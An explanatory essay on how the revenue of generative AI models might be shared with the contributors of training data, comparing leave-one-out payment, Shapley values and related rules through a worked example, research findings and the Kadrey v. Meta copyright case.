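# How to divide the value of a trained AI model among the people whose data trained it

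## What is being divided, and among whom

Generative AI models produce text, images, music and software code on request. Companies train them by running a program over an enormous collection of existing works, and the program adjusts itself until it can produce similar material. People made most of those works for other purposes, and most of these people have received nothing for the use of their work in training. The models bring in a great deal of money. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for sharing it with the people behind the data, but the rules produce very different divisions. Courts are still working out what the law requires.

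The developer is the company that trains a model and earns money from it. A contributor is any person or organization whose work or data the developer used. Contributors do not always own the copyright in what they made. The copyright owner, called the rightsholder, is often a publisher or record label.

### How many works become one model

The core of a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how a language model gets its weights. They start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. The developer converts text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. The training software compares the predictions with the real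 text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. In the Office's example, training on a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" makes "people" a little more likely after "there are few". Training on a Lemony Snicket novel that contains "There are few sights sadder" shifts the same weights towards "sights". After a vast number of these corrections, the weights are a compromise among all the texts. Image and music models learn by the same kind of repeated correction.

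Developers also adjust how much each source influences the model. They discard pages that look worthless, remove duplicates, and often train on favoured sources such as Wikipedia more times than on the rest. So a work's effect on the model depends partly on choices its author had no part in.

Nobody can point to the part of a trained model that holds a given novel, and for most works there is probably no such part. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. They measured this by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. At that rate, a recent model they mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens.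 This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in their experiments had 1.5 billion weights, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the larger model to contain all its training text. On real text, their models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to keep general patterns in place of the details of single passages.

A model can, however, contain a nearly complete copy of a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every few characters to the end of the book. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry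 Potter novel almost entirely, and the opening words of the Harry Potter book were enough to make it produce a near-perfect copy of the whole. Google's claim to the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data is therefore too strong as a general statement.

Even a perfect copy of a work in a model's weights is little evidence of how much money the work brings in. A model might recite a novel flawlessly and earn nothing from it because its customers pay for help with spreadsheets, a skill it learned from thousands of textbooks that left no recognisable trace. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data used to form an ability can become redundant once the model has it. They add that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing one mixture of data with another are different experiments, and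 that an estimate for one does not carry over to the others. A work's "contribution" can therefore mean more than one thing.

### The total, the split and the payee

People arguing about how to pay contributors often treat three separate decisions as one: how large the contributors' total share should be, how they should split it, and who should actually receive the money.

The total depends on what one counts. Revenue overstates it, since the developer has to pay for computers and engineers. A better starting point is the surplus, the value the parties create together beyond what they would have without a deal. To estimate what they would have without one, *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing the model with one trained only on works in the public domain. If a developer could do nearly as well on free material,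 a deal with rightsholders adds little. The Copyright Office cites some evidence that this can happen. Researchers trained an image generator on about 70 million freely licensed pictures and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known commercial model, with less than 3% as much data. The total may also depend on whether contributors negotiate singly or together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that they should negotiate together because the market for information will otherwise fail and the supply of shared knowledge will suffer.

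A formula for splitting money among copyright owners may not determine how much money they split. In the main scheme of Wang and colleagues, a calculation fixes each owner's fraction of a pot, but the developer would normally choose the size of the pot. In an appendix, they add the developer to the calculation as another party, so the same formula determines both the size of the pot and each owner's share. It matters which version a proposal uses, because owners could divide the pot fairly and still receive only 2% of the revenue between them.

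Who should be paid is a separate question. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers, whose interests conflict. An author wants to earn as much as possible from a work, and each intermediary wants a larger part of the same transaction. An author may have signed the rights away to a publisher, and a forum's users may have granted the forum broad rights by accepting its terms. Even a carefully computed share can therefore go to a company without reaching the people who made the material. This seems to happen in most existing data deals, since only six of the 73 that Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* mention sharing revenue with those people. Some creators also care more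 about credit than money. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence may satisfy some financial interests without detailed tracing of sources, but that a writer who wants a reputation needs the tracing.

The public is another possible payee. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, announces a paper that tries to separate what AI developers add to their models from the algorithms and training data that other people, or the public at large, supplied. The developer can also be several companies. For example, Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Nvidia and Perplexity trained them further to make their own models.

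A country could settle each of these points separately. It could set a levy of 5% of revenue, split the proceeds by the number of works, and pay authors even where publishers hold the rights. Someone who objects to such a scheme may object to only one part of it.

### A developer and three sources of data

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. A developer, L, can use data from three contributors, A, B and C. A and B are news agencies that report the same events, and C is an archive of computer code. Without L, the contributors can't make anything of value. With L, data from A or B adds 60, and having both adds no more than having one. Data from C adds 40, so all four together make 100. The numbers are in millions of dollars, and for simplicity nobody has any costs.

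Game theorists describe such a situation with a value function, written v(S), which gives the value that any group S of parties could create on its own. Here it comes to this:

| Group | Value |
|---|---|
| Any group without L | 0 |
| L alone | 0 |
| L with A, with B, or with both | 60 |
| L with C | 40 |
| L with C and at least one of A and B | 100 |

None of the four has anything without a deal, so the surplus is the full 100. Every group without the developer has a value of zero because the example treats the developer as indispensable, as Wang and colleagues do in their appendix. The example also assumes that everybody knows v, whereas nobody knows what a real model would have earned with a different set of sources. Wang and colleagues instead calculate how likely a model trained only on the data of group S would have been to produce the output that a customer chose. They concede that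 this is a surrogate for the missing revenue figures.

Two sources are substitutes if they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and complements if they are worth more. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) measures this by subtracting the value of each source from the value of the pair. Once L is present, A and B give 60 − 60 − 60 = −60, so they are perfect substitutes, while A and C give 100 − 60 − 40 = 0, so their values simply add up. Starting with neither L nor C, the two give 40 − 0 − 0 = 40, so they are complements.

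The value of a source therefore depends on what other data the developer already has. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) defines the value of new data Y to someone who already holds X as f(Y|X) = f(X ∪ Y) − f(X), the value of the two combined minus the value of X. B is worth 60 to a developer with no data, but nothing to one that already has A. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list this dependence on the buyer's other data as one reason why data has no uniform price.

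Real training data shows both patterns. Zhang and colleagues studied 50,000 samples for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The samples came from 13 public sources and covered eight fields, including mathematics, code and dialogue. Samples from different fields tended to complement each other, while samples within a field were partly redundant. A well-chosen 1,000 samples also improved the model more than all 50,000 did (0.694 against 0.548 on their measure), so adding data can make a model worse. These results concern only fine-tuning, and they measure how well a model predicts text, not profit. Still, they suggest that the example is too simple in two ways. News and code might well be worth more together than 60 plus 40, and in reality v can fall when another source joins.

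### Necessary parties and the two blades of the scissors

A party is necessary for some amount of value if that amount would not exist without it. L is necessary for all 100, and C for 40. Neither A nor B is necessary for any amount, because each can replace the other, but the 60 is lost if both are absent. A party contributes if it raises the value of at least one group by joining it. All four parties contribute. A, for instance, raises the value of a group containing only L from 0 to 60. A and B therefore contribute without being necessary, and much of the disagreement over payment is about what such parties are owed.

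L and C present a different, long-standing difficulty. In Book I of *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill considered whether nature contributes more to farming than to manufacturing, and he thought the question confused. When two conditions are equally necessary for an effect, he wrote, it is "unmeaning" to say that one produced a certain share of it and the other the rest. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to making thirty.

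The 40 that L and C make together is a case of this kind. All of it would be lost without either one, so crediting each with the full loss gives a total of 80. The 60 would remain if either A or B were removed, so judging them singly credits the pair with nothing. v gives a clear answer only between the news and the code, because given L, the news adds 60 and the code adds 40.

Mill's remark about rent bears more directly on payment. He argues that land commands a price because its quantity is limited, not because nature does so much in agriculture, as earlier writers had supposed. In his view, air would command a price too if somebody could fence it off. A price can therefore reflect how scarce a thing is without measuring how much it contributes. A's reports teach the model just as much whether or not B exists, but a buyer will offer less for them if B does.

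Mill's scissors argument shows that there is no hidden fact about which of two indispensable parties made the larger part. It does not show that all divisions are equally good, since people can have reasons for a division that are not measurements: to treat like cases alike, to keep new work coming, or to respect what each side could get elsewhere. The scissors are also an all-or-nothing case, whereas training data comes in amounts. A developer with half the data usually has a worse model rather than none, so one can at least ask how much a little more of each source would add.

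Four rules for dividing the 100 reflect these reasons in different ways. Leave-one-out payment pays each party according to how much the value falls when that party alone is removed from the full group. The Shapley value adds the parties one at a time, credits each with the value it adds, and averages these credits over all 24 possible orders. A common pool does not use v. L pays a sum set by law or a collective agreement, and a distribution key, such as the number of works each contributor supplied, divides it among A, B and C. Symmetric bargaining is based on the power to refuse, and gives equal shares of the surplus to parties with equal power to block the deal.

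## Paying each contributor what the model would lose without its data

Under leave-one-out payment, each party i receives its leave-one-out value, v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full group. In the example, v(N) is 100, so the only other figure needed for each party is v(N without i), the value the others could still create.

| Party removed | Value of the rest | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|
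| L (developer) | 0 | 100 |
| A (news) | 100 | 0 |
| B (news) | 100 | 0 |
| C (code) | 60 | 40 |

The payments add up to 140, but the four parties have only 100 to share. The excess arises because the rule counts the 40 from the code twice, once for L and once for C. Each news agency gets zero because the other could replace it, although the developer would lose 60 if both left.

A scheme could avoid the excess by paying only the contributors and letting L keep the rest, which here gives C 40 and L 60. But the payments can still exceed the value the data adds. If an archive of programs and a set of manuals explaining them add 50 together but nothing separately, removing either one lowers the model's value by 50, so the developer would owe 100 for data that added 50. A scheme could instead shrink every payment in proportion until the total fits, which gives L about 71 and C about 29. The payments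 then no longer equal what the model would lose, and A and B still get nothing. The rule can also produce negative payments. Zhang and colleagues found in fine-tuning that some data makes a model worse, and the rule, taken literally, would charge the owner of such data.

### The most a developer would pay

The argument for the rule is that a developer has no reason to pay more for a source than the source adds to its model. Suppose L already has the news and is deciding whether to license C's archive. The most it can sensibly pay is 40, since it would gain 5 at a price of 35 and lose 5 at 45. If a law or formula sets the price at 45, L does better to leave the code out, and C gets nothing. B's reports are worth nothing to a developer that already has A's. Anyone who proposes paying a source more than its leave-one-out value has to explain why the developer would not do without it.

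The rule also resembles the standard economic account of wages. A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until one more worker adds only as much revenue as the wage, so each worker is paid their marginal product. A baker therefore earns roughly what the bakery would lose if one baker left, even though the bakery would produce nothing if they all did. In the textbook case where doubling every input doubles the output, paying each unit of input its marginal product uses up the revenue exactly. Leave-one-out payments are not guaranteed to add up to the model's value, because each is based on removing a whole source of data rather than a small amount of it.

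It also takes comparatively little computation. With 20 contributors, a developer needs the full model and 20 others, each trained without one contributor's data. A rule based on every possible group of contributors requires about a million models.

L would pay C at most 40, but the price could be lower, because C has no other buyer in the example and would be better off selling for 10 than not selling at all. A price of 40 would give C the whole gain from the deal. The most L would pay A or B also depends on what data L already has. Leave-one-out payment values every contributor as though it were the last to arrive. That assumption is realistic for a developer that has collected the rest of its data from the web for free, but much less so for one that has yet to buy any.

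### One book in Meta's training data

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told *The Verge* in 2024 that individual creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content", as Robertson reported. He said Meta would probably make some deals for useful material but would rather walk away if others demanded payment, as it had from news outlets. He added that Meta pays for content "when it's valuable to people", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

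Meta's lawyers developed the argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, among them Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued the company for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries, websites that offer free downloads of works whether or not they are in copyright. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that any single book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". It adds that, because authors usually keep the right to license their books for training, a developer would have to conduct hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of separate negotiations over works of negligible value. Meta concludes that no market for such licences could form.

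An expert witness for Meta said that one book changed the model's performance by less than 0.06% on industry-standard benchmarks, a change "no different from noise", according to Futurism, which relays a report in *Vanity Fair*. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, so the percentage describes test scores, not revenue. Futurism doesn't give the size of the model, the choice of benchmarks or the number of training runs, all of which affect how meaningful the figure is.

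Meta's comparison with noise does not show that a book is worth nothing, because the test was far too coarse. Training involves some randomness, so two models trained on identical data will score slightly differently, and a test can't detect an effect smaller than that difference. An effect too small to detect could still be worth a lot of money. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). One millionth of the lower figure, a share 600 times smaller than 0.06%, is $460,000. This is not an estimate of what a book is worth, since test scores do not convert into revenue at any known rate.

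An average over many questions can also hide a large effect on a few of them. A model that has never seen a particular memoir may score just as well on science and grammar, yet fail on questions about the memoir. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much training data changes the model's confidence in each individual prediction. Specialised works would earn little under a payment rule based on the average, but might earn more under one based on the questions that concern them.

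Meta won on the authors' claim about training in June 2025, for reasons other than the value of a single book. Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it put the books to a new purpose. He held that under U.S. copyright law, authors cannot count lost licence fees for a transformative use as harm, so it was irrelevant whether a market for training licences existed. He considered it a much more promising argument that AI-written books would take sales from the authors' books, but thought they had presented no meaningful evidence of this.

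Leave-one-out values also undervalue work that the developer has already pirated. A licensed copy of a book adds nothing to a model that already has an unlicensed copy, so the licence is worth nothing however good the book is. Here the pirated copy takes the place of agency B. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by the authors' lawyers in the case, describes a Meta strategy paper that applied this reasoning to purchasing. The paper proposed a "gap approach", in which the company would license only content that it did not already have from Anna's Archive, a compilation of shadow libraries. Anyone who wants to pay authors by leave-one-out value therefore has to define removal as removing every copy of a work, including those the developer took without permission.

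A developer's refusal to pay is also not clear evidence that it puts a low value on the data. Meta says its talks with publishers failed because the publishers lacked the necessary rights, had too few titles or asked for unrealistic sums. The authors' lawyers quote an internal warning that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use strategy, its legal argument that it needed no permission. A developer with that worry might refuse to pay for a book it knew was useful.

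### Estimating a removal without retraining

The direct way to find a source's leave-one-out value is to retrain the model without that source and compare the two models. Nobody could afford to do this for each of a million books. Influence functions are a mathematical method that uses the model already trained to estimate the result of retraining.

Training looks for the weights that make the average error over n examples as small as possible. Suppose one example, i, counted for slightly more or slightly less in that average. The best weights would shift a little, and calculus gives the size and direction of the shift without any new training. Deleting the example amounts to reducing its share of the average from 1/n to nothing, so the estimate multiplies the rate of change by 1/n. The last step is to work out what the shifted weights do to the error on some test question. The full estimate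 is:

change in test error ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the error on example i, which describes how that error changes as each weight changes, and g_test is the same for the test question. H is the curvature of the average error, or how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their best values. A positive result means the model would do worse on the question without the example. If thousands of other examples teach the same thing, the curvature in the relevant direction is high, so deleting one of them hardly changes the weights.

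Sun and colleagues note that these methods are efficient but rely on assumptions about the training, such as that the error is convex. A convex error is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. The error of a large neural network has many low points, and retraining without an example may lead the weights to a different one.

The formula has a second weakness that matters more for payment. Because it is a straight-line approximation, it estimates the loss from removing a group of examples by adding up its estimates for the members. Even if it correctly valued A and B at zero each, it would put the loss of both at zero, when the true figure is 60. Exact individual values have the same limitation. In Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), the data scientist James Zou objects that leave-one-out values miss the interactions between data points, which can be complicated. He and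 Amirata Ghorbani turned to the Shapley value for this reason.

### Groups that withdraw together

The leave-one-out formula also works for a group. Removing A and B together takes the value from 100 to 40, so the pair has a value of 60 although each has a value of zero alone. If the two agencies merged, the rule would pay the new company 60, even though the reports and the model would be the same. C would still get 40, and if L pays only the contributors, the amount it keeps would fall from 60 to nothing. The rule therefore favours concentrated ownership of similar works. A publisher with the rights to a whole genre counts as one party, but if its writers held those rights individually, they would count as thousands.

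Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist, focuses on the group's value in his reply to Zuckerberg, *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value...?* (2024). He agrees that the average person or small organisation probably has almost no influence on the benchmarks Meta cares about, and that a payment based on that influence would be small. Such payments might even increase inequality, if most people got 50 cents and a few got a windfall. But Vincent thinks Zuckerberg's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that creators will never coordinate. If everybody demanded a stop to training, the production of models would more or less cease. Vincent doesn't want that to happen, but uses this extreme case to show that creators have bargaining power as a group that isn't reflected in the value of each person's data. He also expects coordination to be easier online than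 in a workplace, because people could join a group with a single click and software could then manage access to their data.

The extreme case shows that individual values can be a poor guide to a group's value, but not how large a group must be for this to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is trained on a million equal sources and that its value grows with the logarithm of their number, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of value.

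| Sources that leave | Fall in the model's value | Sum of their leave-one-out values |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.000007% | 0.000007% |
| Half | 5% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 17% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 33% | 7.2% |

Under this assumption, leave-one-out payments to all million contributors would total about 7% of the model's value. Yet a strike by half of them would reduce that value by only 5%, because the other half's data could train the model nearly as well. Size alone gives a group little leverage until almost everyone has joined. A much smaller group can have more leverage if it controls a kind of data that nobody else can supply, as the two news agencies do in the example. Vincent's argument is therefore much stronger for all the publishers of medical journals, say, than for a random tenth of everyone who writes online.

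Books may be a group of this kind. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they make especially valuable training data because they are well written and stay coherent at length, which helps a model handle long texts. One Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Spread over a million books, that is at most $100 each, which may well be less than the cost of negotiating a contract. So Meta could be right that one book isn't worth a negotiation, even if books as a class are worth a great deal. Chhabria made a similar distinction, and expected developers to license large numbers of books at once if the law required them to pay.

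It is harder to say how much a model would lose without books. Meta first downloaded the shadow library LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether such works were worth licensing, and it also built models without LibGen. The authors' lawyers say only that the pirated works made Meta's models "marginally better" than some competitors. The lawyers had reason to argue both ways, because they wanted to show that books were valuable enough to license and that Meta could have managed without pirating them. Chhabria presumed that a model whose only books were in the public domain would perform significantly worse than one that also had copyrighted books. However, the image generator trained on freely licensed pictures did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests that the loss could be small, although pictures may be easier to replace than books.

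Chhabria also suggested, in effect, a market test. If developers had to pay for copyrighted books or go without them, and chose to go without, they would show that they needed the books less than they say. No court has yet forced that choice on Meta, but plaintiffs have begun to sue over larger collections of works. In May 2026 five publishing houses and the novelist Scott Turow brought a class action against the company in Manhattan, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Kadrey* concerned the books of thirteen authors, whereas the new complaint covers the publishers' entire operations, including textbooks and scientific journals, according to The Next Web (2026). Removing one book at a time cannot measure what Llama would lose without those catalogues.

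## Paying each contributor its average contribution

Leave-one-out payment gives the two news agencies nothing because it measures what each adds only after the other has supplied its reports. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what a party adds over every order in which the parties could join, so it also includes what each agency would add if it joined before the other.

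In the order A, L, C, B, agency A adds nothing, because nobody can make a model without the developer, L. L then adds 60, C adds 40, and B adds nothing, because the group already has A's reports. B gets the credit for the news if the order is L, B, C, A. The credits in any order total 100 because they cover the whole rise from zero to the full value, so the averages also total 100.

With n parties, the payment to party i is:

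φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. Agency A adds 60 to L alone, 60 to L with C, and nothing to any other group. For each of those two groups, exactly its members come before A in two of the 24 orders, so A receives 60 × 4/24 = 10.

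Splitting the example into a news game worth 60 and a code game worth 40 makes the other payments easier to find. The news game has three parties and six possible orders of arrival. L collects the 60 in the four orders where at least one agency arrives before it. A collects it only in the order L, A, B, and B only in the order L, B, A. In the code game, whichever of L and C arrives second collects the 40, so each averages 20.

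| Party | News | Code | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (developer) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A (news) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B (news) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C (code) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A and B now get something because each would be useful to a developer that lacked the other. They still get much less than C, although the news is worth more than the code. In general, if any one of k sources is enough, the developer keeps k/(k + 1) of the value. With nine agencies instead of two, L would keep 54 of the 60 and each agency would get about 0.67. If L needed all nine, it would keep only 6.

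### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible value function.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ φᵢ = v(N) | The payments add up to the full value. |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i or j, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Parties that add the same to every group get the same. |
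| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 | A party that never adds anything gets nothing. |
| Additivity | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) | Payments for two sources of value, taken together, equal the sum of the payments for each. |

Efficiency means that the payments add up to exactly the model's value, so the developer never owes 140 for a model worth 100, and no money is left over. Symmetry means that a famous newspaper and an unknown blog earn the same if their texts add the same value to every possible model, regardless of reputation or what the work cost. Under the null player axiom, a contributor whose data never helps gets nothing, however long the data took to make. An even split satisfies the other three axioms but not this one. If four contributors would get 25 each, a fifth could bring a file of random characters and collect 20.

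Additivity requires that a contributor's payments, calculated separately for each of a developer's sources of income, add up to the payment calculated once on the combined income. The sources might be a chatbot and a programming tool, for example. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) applies this requirement to a model that performs several tasks.

Leave-one-out payment satisfies every axiom except efficiency. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes the family to which both rules belong, called semivalues. A semivalue averages what a party adds to different groups, with weights that depend only on the size of the group. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest group. The Banzhaf value, another semivalue, weights every group equally.

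| Party | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 65 | 60 |
| A | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 115 | 100 |

Only Shapley's weights guarantee efficiency, meaning that the payments add up to the total value being divided, whatever the value function. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) defends the axioms as a way to value each piece of data in proportion to its actual contribution, but it lists efficiency as a further desirable property rather than an axiom of equity. On that view, the axiom that separates the Shapley value from leave-one-out payment is only an accounting requirement.

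### From single examples to royalties

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the Shapley value to training data and called their version Data Shapley. Jia and several co-authors also applied it to training data that year. The parties are training examples or sources of data, and v(S) is the test performance of a model trained on S alone.

Jia explains the method with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple program that labels a new picture by copying the label of the most similar picture it has stored. Suppose it has stored three pictures whose labels, from most to least similar, are right, wrong and right. The full classifier uses only the first picture and gives the right answer. Leave-one-out values are therefore 1, 0 and 0, but Jia's formula gives Shapley values of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The third picture has a value of 1/3 because it gives the right answer on its own, and it comes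 first in a third of the orders in which the pictures can be added. The second has a negative value because adding it turns a right answer into a wrong one in one of the six orders.

The third picture has no effect on how the full classifier answers this question. It gets credit for its effect on smaller classifiers that nobody uses, much as agency B gets its 10 for what it adds to models without A. This could be seen as fair payment for a backup, or as payment for a contribution that was never made.

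For this type of classifier, the calculation needs little more than sorting the pictures by similarity. Jia and her co-authors ran it on 1.5 million photographs from Flickr, and it took a few seconds per test image. There is no such shortcut for large generative models, which also have no single right answer to score their performance against.

Wang and colleagues instead score a model by how likely it is to produce the work that a customer chose. For a picture x made in response to a prompt Q, their value function is:

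v(S; x) = log [ p_S(x | Q) / p_∅(x | Q) ]

Here p_S is that probability for a model trained with the data of group S, and p_∅ is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain works. Suppose the public-domain model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the picture. Suppose also that adding one painter's works multiplies that chance by 100, adding another's multiplies it by 10, and adding both multiplies it by 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, the values of these three groups are 2, 1 and 3, so the painters' Shapley values are 2 and 1.

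The Shapley Royalty Share is an owner's Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values set to zero. The first painter's share is two thirds. If the customer pays a price P and the developer sets aside a fraction β for copyright owners, owner i receives:

P × β × φᵢ / Σ φⱼ

The developer could calculate contributors' shares for a random sample of transactions, rather than for all of the millions made each day, and apply the average shares to its total income.

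In their first test, Wang and colleagues treated Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the copyright owners. They fine-tuned an image model on different combinations of the four painters' works and averaged the shares over 20 pictures of each kind. The painter whose style a picture resembled got the largest share, and when the prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, those three shared the royalty. A similar test used the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. A third test used images of animals and furniture. For a picture of an aquarium fish, the aquarium fish images got the largest share, followed by other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture, as expected.

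The text experiment used a language model with 410 million weights, trained on general web pages and then fine-tuned on combinations of five sources: medical abstracts, full medical papers, Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub, and proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages.

| Text to be produced | Result |
|---|---|
| An English medical abstract about how the spine moves in walking | Medical abstracts highest, medical papers also high, Wikipedia slightly positive, Parliament negative |
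| Short algebra problems | Wikipedia positive, all others very low or negative |
| A speech in Swedish about toxic waste | Parliament high, all others close to zero |
| Posts from question-and-answer sites, many about programming | GitHub highest |

The method ranks sources sensibly, but a simple measure of similarity between the new work and each source would probably have passed most of these tests. None of them checks whether a source with twice the share contributed twice as much. The painting test also started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a vast collection of web images. That collection very likely included the four painters' works, so the baseline was not free of the data whose contribution the test was supposed to measure.

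When Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which were not in any owner's data, the four brands got nearly equal shares. They count this as a success because no brand gained an undue advantage. But because the shares always add up to one, four brands that contributed almost nothing to a Coca-Cola logo would still divide the entire royalty for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency axiom "loses meaning" once a scheme pays out according to ratios of Shapley values, because the value in the formula is no longer the money being divided. They suggest that another semivalue might suit royalties better.

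### How much depends on additivity

Additivity is the least intuitive axiom, and Shapley's proof depends heavily on it. The proof starts with a game in which one particular group creates a fixed value together, and nothing if any member is missing. The other three axioms alone determine the division, giving outsiders nothing and the members, who are interchangeable, equal shares. Mill's pair of scissors is such a game, and each blade gets half.

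Every value function is a sum of games of this kind, some of them negative. The running example combines four games, worth 60 for L with A, 60 for L with B, −60 for L, A and B together, and 40 for L with C. The third game is negative because two agencies are worth no more than one. Equal division gives A 30 from the first game and −20 from the third, for a total of 10. L gets 30 + 30 − 20 + 20 = 60. This is the only possible division because additivity requires each contributor's total to be the sum of its shares in the separate games.

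The division of the negative game is debatable. L bears a third of the correction, although only A's and B's reports overlap. If the two agencies bore all of it, they would get nothing and L would get 80. This would violate symmetry, because the overlap disappears if any one of L, A or B is absent. But few people have firm opinions about how to share a fictitious loss, and here the way it is shared determines whether the agencies receive anything.

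Without additivity, other rules become possible. One is the shrunken form of leave-one-out payment, which in this example satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom and gives L about 71 and C about 29. But the payments change if the developer keeps separate accounts for its two businesses. L would then get 60 from the news business and 20 from the code business, for a total of 80, and C would get 20 from the code business. The developer could therefore move about 9 from C to L by keeping separate accounts. This is a good practical argument for additivity, which ensures that payments don't depend on how the accounts are kept.

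The argument against additivity is that combining two businesses can change how much the parties depend on each other. A developer that sells only programming help needs C for all of its income, while one that also sells news needs C for only 40% and could survive a dispute. If dependence should influence payment, C's share should reflect this difference, but additivity rules that out.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) replaces the differences in Shapley's formula with ratios. If contributor i's data raises the value of a group from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), i's contribution to that group is v(S ∪ {i})/v(S) − 1. The method is meant for organizations that pool their data to train a model for their own use, as hospitals might. Each organization receives a copy of the model instead of money. The largest contributor gets the full version,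 and the others may get weaker ones, depending on how strictly the rule is set.

Their example compares data that raises a model's accuracy from 10% to 20% with data that raises it from 90% to 92%. The ordinary Shapley value, which uses differences, rewards the first 5 times as much as the second, and their version, which uses ratios, rewards it 45 times as much. They mistakenly say the ordinary value would reward the second more. Their version meets nearly the same fairness conditions as the ordinary one, including symmetry and a form of the null player axiom. These conditions don't include additivity, so more than one formula can satisfy them.

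Ratios are poorly suited to dividing money between a developer and its contributors. In the running example, every group is worth zero before L joins it. Because dividing by zero is impossible, Filter and colleagues count L's joining as no contribution. L therefore gets nothing, even though it is the only indispensable party, and C gets slightly more than half of the total.

### The choice of a value function

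The axioms determine how to divide v but not how to measure it. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of a probability, which splits the royalty between the two painters about 67 to 33. With the same figures, the probability itself would split it about 55 to 45. Both measures rank all models in the same order, so a developer choosing the best model could use either.

Diehl and Wilson argue that this freedom is common and that it makes the values arbitrary. Besides the scale of the score, an analyst has to choose how heavily to weigh different errors and how to score very small groups. They give the example of a statistical model with 100 variables and 1,000 records. The standard method can't fit it to fewer than 100 records, yet the Shapley formula requires a value for groups of 10 or 50. The analyst could use another method for those groups or treat them as worthless, and either choice is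 defensible.

Experiments on several public datasets measured how much the choice of settings changes payouts. One experiment varied only the minimum size a group needed to count as having a model, from zero to a tenth of the data. In a credit dataset, the median person's payout differed by about five times the average payout between the least and most favourable settings, and some people's differed by up to 15 times the average. Someone who wanted to favour particular contributors could search for the most helpful setting with little extra work and later defend it as reasonable.

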